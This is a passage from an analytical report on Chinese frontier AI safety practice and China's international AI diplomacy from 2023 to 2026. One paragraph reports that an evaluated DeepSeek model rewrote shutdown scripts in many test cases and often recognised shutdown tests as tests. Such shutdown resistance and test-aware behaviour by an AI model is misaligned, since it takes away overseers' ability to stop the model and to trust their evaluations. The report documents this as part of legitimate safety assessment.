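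Companies may have run tests that they kept private, as SemiAnalysis acknowledged, but they seem to have few people to run them. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) estimates that the main Chinese developers each have five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. This is a rough guess by two organisers who were seeking donations for their own auditing project, though they say it draws on contacts inside the companies.

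Two releases in 2026 suggest that practice has begun to change. One was GLM-5.3, which Zhipu announced in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) compares it to American systems. Zhipu delayed publishing the weights and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, an approach Concordia AI described as a staged release. A delay gives defenders time to fix their software, but Zhipu conceded that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public.

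DeepSeek went further and paid for an outside evaluation, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The testers examined five areas of risk: cyberattacks, biological threats, chemical threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They ran the model with and without guardrails (protections added around the model) and compared it with its predecessor and three competing models. They judged its dangerous capabilities to be weaker than those of the best models in all five areas. The model could help people find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target on its own.

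The safeguards were weaker. Under attacks that adapted to the model's defences, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, but anyone running the open weights can leave them off. The model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 per cent of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12 per cent with them. It often recognised shutdown tests as tests, so these percentages are a poor guide to its behaviour in real use.

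DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and had no say over the findings, but Concordia is now a paid evaluator of a company whose conduct it also assesses in its annual survey. The testers used the model only through its public interface. The model's version number suggests that it dates from mid-August, but the results came out only on 26 November.

### Concordia's risk monitor

Concordia also tests models on its own initiative. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform gives each model a capability score and a safety score, and combines them into a risk index. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that in the first results, from 2025, the highest index recorded had risen over a year by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biological risks, 17 per cent for chemical risks and 50 per cent for loss of control. The index stayed low for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

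In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of its testing platform three weeks earlier, so changes to the tests may explain some of the increase.

By mid-2026 the platform covered 47 models. Shanghai AI Laboratory director Zhou Bowen has argued that safety should rise in step with capability along a "45-degree line". The Cognitive Revolution reports that on Concordia's charts, proprietary models, mostly American, are on or above that line, while open-weight models, mostly Chinese, tend to fall below it. Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI found a similar order when testing how easily people could break models' safeguards.

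Labenz thinks OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the American lead, and that other American developers are only slightly ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic sponsors the podcast. Concordia, working from Beijing, can publish unflattering results about Chinese models in both Chinese and English. This is also evidence against the suspicion that it has to protect them.

### Why companies leave so much to the state

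One explanation is that Chinese companies treat safety as compliance. Regulators mainly check content before they approve a product, so companies seeking approval test for that. Labenz offers a more sympathetic explanation, that companies and regulators both see setting standards as the government's job, and a company that published its own framework would be overstepping.

This may explain the missing frameworks, but not the missing test results, since a company can publish those without setting a standard. Companies also help shape the rules. China Media Project found that 10 of the 17 companies in the AIIA commitments had contributed to the national standards for generative AI, which leave out frontier risks. If companies wait for the state to set frontier standards and the state keeps those standards voluntary, no company will be required to run the tests.

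Some start-ups have another reason, according to Labenz. Because they release models that are months behind the American ones, they assume that any disaster would already have happened. That argument weakens as the gap closes, and GLM-5.3 had nearly closed it in hacking.

State-backed benchmarks have not filled this gap. CAICT and AIIA launched an AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 that covered ethics, data security and content, with a few questions on hazardous chemicals and hostility to humanity. CAICT's later tests of coding models were closer to frontier risk, and Concordia AI reports that most of those models lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains that companies take part in CAICT's assessments by registering for them. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026)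 describes another state-led benchmark, which addresses data leaks and hallucinations.

### Expert opinion

Concordia's claim that frontier risk was already a common topic among experts in 2023 looks somewhat generous given its own tallies of conference programmes. At WAIC, 10 of 133 forums dealt with AI safety or governance in 2023, and 15 of 107 did in 2024. Concordia had also cited the Zhongguancun Forum as evidence in 2023, but it later found that none of that year's six AI forums there had focused on the subject. Speakers may still have discussed frontier risk at forums on other topics.

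That description fits the years since better. In June 2024 the chief executive of the start-up Baichuan compared AGI's potential to cause human extinction to that of nuclear bombs. In July 2025 WAIC held its first plenary on AI safety, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that AI could be misused for weapons. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

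Chinese organizations that discussed a danger did not always give it priority. CAICT ranked loss of control medium-to-low, and the *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down. Zhipu, the first of these companies to sign the Seoul commitments, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

### Three judgments, three years later

Concordia was right that Chinese scientists' interest in safety was growing, and the trend proved stronger than its 2023 evidence suggested. The number of safety papers grew several times over, counted by broadly the same rule, and researchers began to test for the dangerous capabilities they had previously neglected. How much of the growth was specific to safety remains uncertain.

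The statement about expert debate was slightly premature. The report accurately described companies as largely passive, and nothing in the later record suggests that Concordia missed serious frontier testing by them in 2023. That description no longer fits Zhipu or DeepSeek as well. A better measure for the industry as a whole is whether companies publish the results of such testing before they release a model, and very few do.

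## Did cooperation with China depend on the forum, as the report said?

China took part in both United Nations meetings and meetings led by Western governments, and the most specific results came from its direct talks with the United States. If successful cooperation with China depended on the right forum, and that forum was the UN, China should have engaged more readily there than at Western-led meetings. UN talks should also have achieved more, but neither happened consistently.

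### Why China prefers the UN

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting for countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Concordia AI called the initiative the most comprehensive document on international AI governance that China had issued. Its main demands are respect for national sovereignty, equal rights for all countries to develop and use AI, and more say for developing countries. Its safety provisions call for people to always keep control of AI, testing to reflect a system's level of risk, and countries to work together to stop terrorists misusing the technology.

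The UN suits these aims because every member has one vote in the General Assembly, where developing countries are the majority. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang also praised the UN's record on nuclear and biological risks and argued that it should play a similar central role in AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

The UN also protects China from exclusion. When a Western government calls a summit, it chooses the guests. Britain's invitation to China for the Bletchley summit was controversial, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, recall. In late 2024 the US organised a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*

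### What China agreed to, and where

| Date | Forum | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit, led by Britain | Signed | Signed |
| March 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution on trustworthy AI | Co-sponsored | Led |
| July 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution on capacity building | Led | Co-sponsored |
| November 2024 | Direct talks: human control of nuclear weapons | Agreed | Agreed |
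| February 2025 | Paris summit, led by France and India | Signed | Refused |
| July 2026 | World AI Cooperation Organization | Founded it | Not among the founders that Chinese state media named |
| September 2026 | Direct talks: AI dialogue and incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| November 2026 | Paris Call, led by France | Did not sign | Did not sign |

China joined 27 other countries and the European Union at Bletchley in signing a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, used the opening session to promote Xi's new initiative and ask for a greater voice for developing countries. China therefore brought its UN agenda to a British summit. In a joint statement with France in May 2024, China spoke well of the Bletchley Declaration and offered to help prepare the Paris summit.

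The two General Assembly resolutions of 2024 are the best evidence for Concordia's claim. The US introduced the first in March, and China joined more than 120 countries in co-sponsoring it. It covers testing, the reporting of AI misuse by third parties, and gaps between rich and poor countries. China introduced the second in July, and the US and more than 140 other countries co-sponsored it. It covers technology sharing, training data in more languages, and safeguards against malicious use. According to Concordia AI, China's ambassador to the UN described the two as complementary and acknowledged a "positive role" for the US.

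But General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments, and these two were broad enough for almost everyone to support. They also depended on the United States and China backing each other's texts. That had changed by September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told a Security Council session that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. A day later China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, endorsed two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. China still preferred the same forum as in 2024, but the American government had changed, and there was no new pair of resolutions.

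China found willing partners at the UN for capacity building, meaning help for poorer countries to develop and use AI. It announced an action plan in September 2024 and formed a "Group of Friends" that December, though it published few details of the group's plans. Most of this cooperation concerns access to technology. For example, a statement on AI that China issued at a forum with African countries in April 2024 dealt with research, technology transfer and exchanges of talent, and only briefly with safety.

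### A world organisation outside the UN

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation but gave few details and no timetable. Ma later suggested that it could complement UN bodies. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty.

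WAICO is an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. It is not part of the UN, but its members commit to upholding the purposes of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day he called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

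That description is generous, because the 2023 initiative had left the question of an international institution to talks at the UN, but three years later China founded one, WAICO, outside the UN with members it had gathered itself. Besides China, Xinhua named Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia as founders, none of them Western. In 2023 China may have cared less about using the UN than about using a forum where developing countries are well represented and Western governments do not set the terms. WAICO's stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, but Xinhua's reports mention no power to test models or inspect developers.

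Xi promoted the organisation on 17 July in his opening speech at the World AI Conference. It was his first in-person appearance there, according to *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026). He said AI should be a "symphony" of cooperation and not one country's "solo performance", as quoted in Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026). The introduction to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the speech, describes the conference as taking place amid tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures between the two countries over frontier models. It presents the conference as a chance for Beijing to offer other countries an alternative model of AI development.

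### Paris and CnAISDA

China sent Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing to the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 as Xi's special representative. Zhang is a member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top 24 officials, and far outranks the vice minister who went to Bletchley. Although the summit was Western-led, China signed the final statement, along with some 60 other signatories. The US and Britain, the two governments that had done most to make safety a subject for such meetings, refused to sign, as Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* also records. The statement was mostly about development, which made it easier for China to accept.

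At a side event in Paris, Chinese institutions launched CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association. It has eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), two bodies under the industry ministry

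Singer and colleagues studied CnAISDA for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. They found that its main job was to represent China abroad and advise the government. It did not seem set up to test frontier models, though some of its members do so separately. It also seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas Britain's AI safety institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. The association's website was only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first.

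CnAISDA's relationship with the state was unclear at first. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, wrote that it had government support, but no serving official publicly confirmed this until July 2025. An official from China's economic planning agency did so that month at the World AI Conference. The association also organised the conference's plenary on AI safety, its first major public activity since Paris.

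The Carnegie researchers took CnAISDA as a sign that China would discuss frontier AI outside the UN. In a document for the launch, its founders proposed using both the UN and other channels, with the UN as the central platform and safety institutes around the world also leading discussions of common risks. They also wanted early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. Relations with Washington were a more practical obstacle than the choice of forum. The US had put one founding member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on a trade blacklist, and American politicians had proposed restricting joint AI research with China. Singapore, by contrast, had already worked with the academy on testing models for weaknesses.

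### What experts agreed among themselves

Track 2 dialogues, in which experts from different countries meet unofficially, depend least on governments and have produced the boldest statements on frontier risks. By May 2024, Concordia AI had counted eight AI dialogues between China and Western countries since 2022, including some that officials also attended. Only two of the eight focused on frontier safety.

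The most productive has been the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose conveners include the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. At the first meeting, in Britain in October 2023, the scientists called for governments to require registration of models above a certain level of capability. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on five red lines that no AI system should cross:

- copying or improving itself without human approval
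- seeking power
- helping people to develop weapons
- carrying out cyberattacks
- deceiving people

Meetings in Venice that September and in Shanghai in July 2025 produced further statements. In the Shanghai statement, the signatories warned that some existing systems could already undermine their creators' controls, and called for red lines that others could verify. They were still asking for a way to enforce the kind of limits they had agreed on 16 months earlier. Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement, so Concordia's account of the dialogue partly describes its own work.

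There is some evidence of influence on official thinking. Researchers at a Chinese state laboratory cited the Venice meeting in a commentary on TC260's first safety framework for a journal that a government cybersecurity body oversees. Yao also became a leading figure in CnAISDA. Other dialogues produced smaller, practical results. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University drew up parallel glossaries of AI terms, which are useful because *anquan* is ambiguous.

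### Official talks with the United States

Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2023 to set up talks between their governments on AI. The two sides met once, in Geneva in May 2024. The director of the US AI Safety Institute took part, so the talks may have covered catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) praised the discussion but also included complaints from Chinese experts about American "hegemony".

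In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents agreed that humans must keep control over nuclear weapons. The agreement was narrow, but it dealt with a catastrophic risk, and China made it outside the UN with its main rival. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, has since proposed adding detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risks, but thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic.

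The dialogue then stopped for about two years. Geopolitechs describes the Trump administration as relatively cold towards it and more concerned with chip restrictions. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in autumn 2025, Xi mentioned good prospects for cooperation on AI, but the American side did not acknowledge discussing AI, according to Concordia AI.

Talks resumed after AI models became much better at hacking. In May 2026, days before Trump visited Beijing, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that new American models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon match them. During the visit, the two presidents agreed to start a new AI dialogue. According to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the talks to keep powerful models away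 from non-state actors. The leaders do not seem to have discussed AI in much depth, and CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* lists it among the important issues they touched on only lightly.

Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 produced more. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They did not make clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, points out that neither government agreed to slow AI development. China's foreign ministry had dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering", and Trump also opposed one.

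The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregator's summary that gives no terms. Just before the meeting, the US had tightened restrictions on AI chip exports to China. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the same day that the two leaders held opposing positions on worldwide rules. Trump was willing to discuss limits with China but not to accept them from an international body.

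Specialists on US–China relations do not expect these talks to achieve much on most subjects. In a survey published by the newsletter ChinaTalk, they gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive official dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. Participants in Track 2 dialogues were more optimistic about nearly every topic.

### Concordia's projections for 2025

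In January 2025 Concordia AI thought the Paris summit offered "substantial potential for engagement". China did engage, at a higher level than before, but the projection was too hopeful about the results. Concordia itself later conceded that the summit had produced no concrete safety protocols.

Concordia also thought the nuclear agreement "could signal" that China was open to AI safety talks with the Trump administration. Xi's remark in South Korea supports this view of China's position, but no such talks followed in 2025.

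Concordia's warning that Track 2 dialogues might struggle to produce more concrete cooperation held up well, since the main result in 2025 was another statement. Concordia was also right that APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, might become more important in China's AI diplomacy. China chaired APEC in 2026 and hosted the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. Concordia added that APEC's usefulness would depend heavily on how much the US took part, and this qualification was more accurate than the 2023 claim about forums.

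### The forum or relations with the US?

Relations with the US mattered more than the forum. China made commitments at British and French summits, in the UN General Assembly and in direct talks, so the choice of forum rarely decided whether it took part. China did not sign the Paris Call of November 2026, whose signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. This is weak evidence that the forum mattered. Only six countries signed, and the US was not one of them, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

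The forum did influence what China talked about. At the UN and in WAICO, China has emphasised access to AI for developing countries, while its talks with the US have dealt with nuclear weapons, hacking and incidents. People who want to discuss frontier risks with Chinese officials therefore have some reason to choose their venue carefully, and a UN venue may not be the best one.

Since 2025 the US has been more selective than China about forums. It refused to sign the Paris summit declaration and rejected global governance of AI at the UN, but accepted direct talks with China once both countries had reason to fear AI-assisted hacking. ORF Middle East reports that Bessent said the US could hold such talks because "we are in the lead". If the talks depend on that lead, they may become harder to sustain in any forum as Chinese models catch up.
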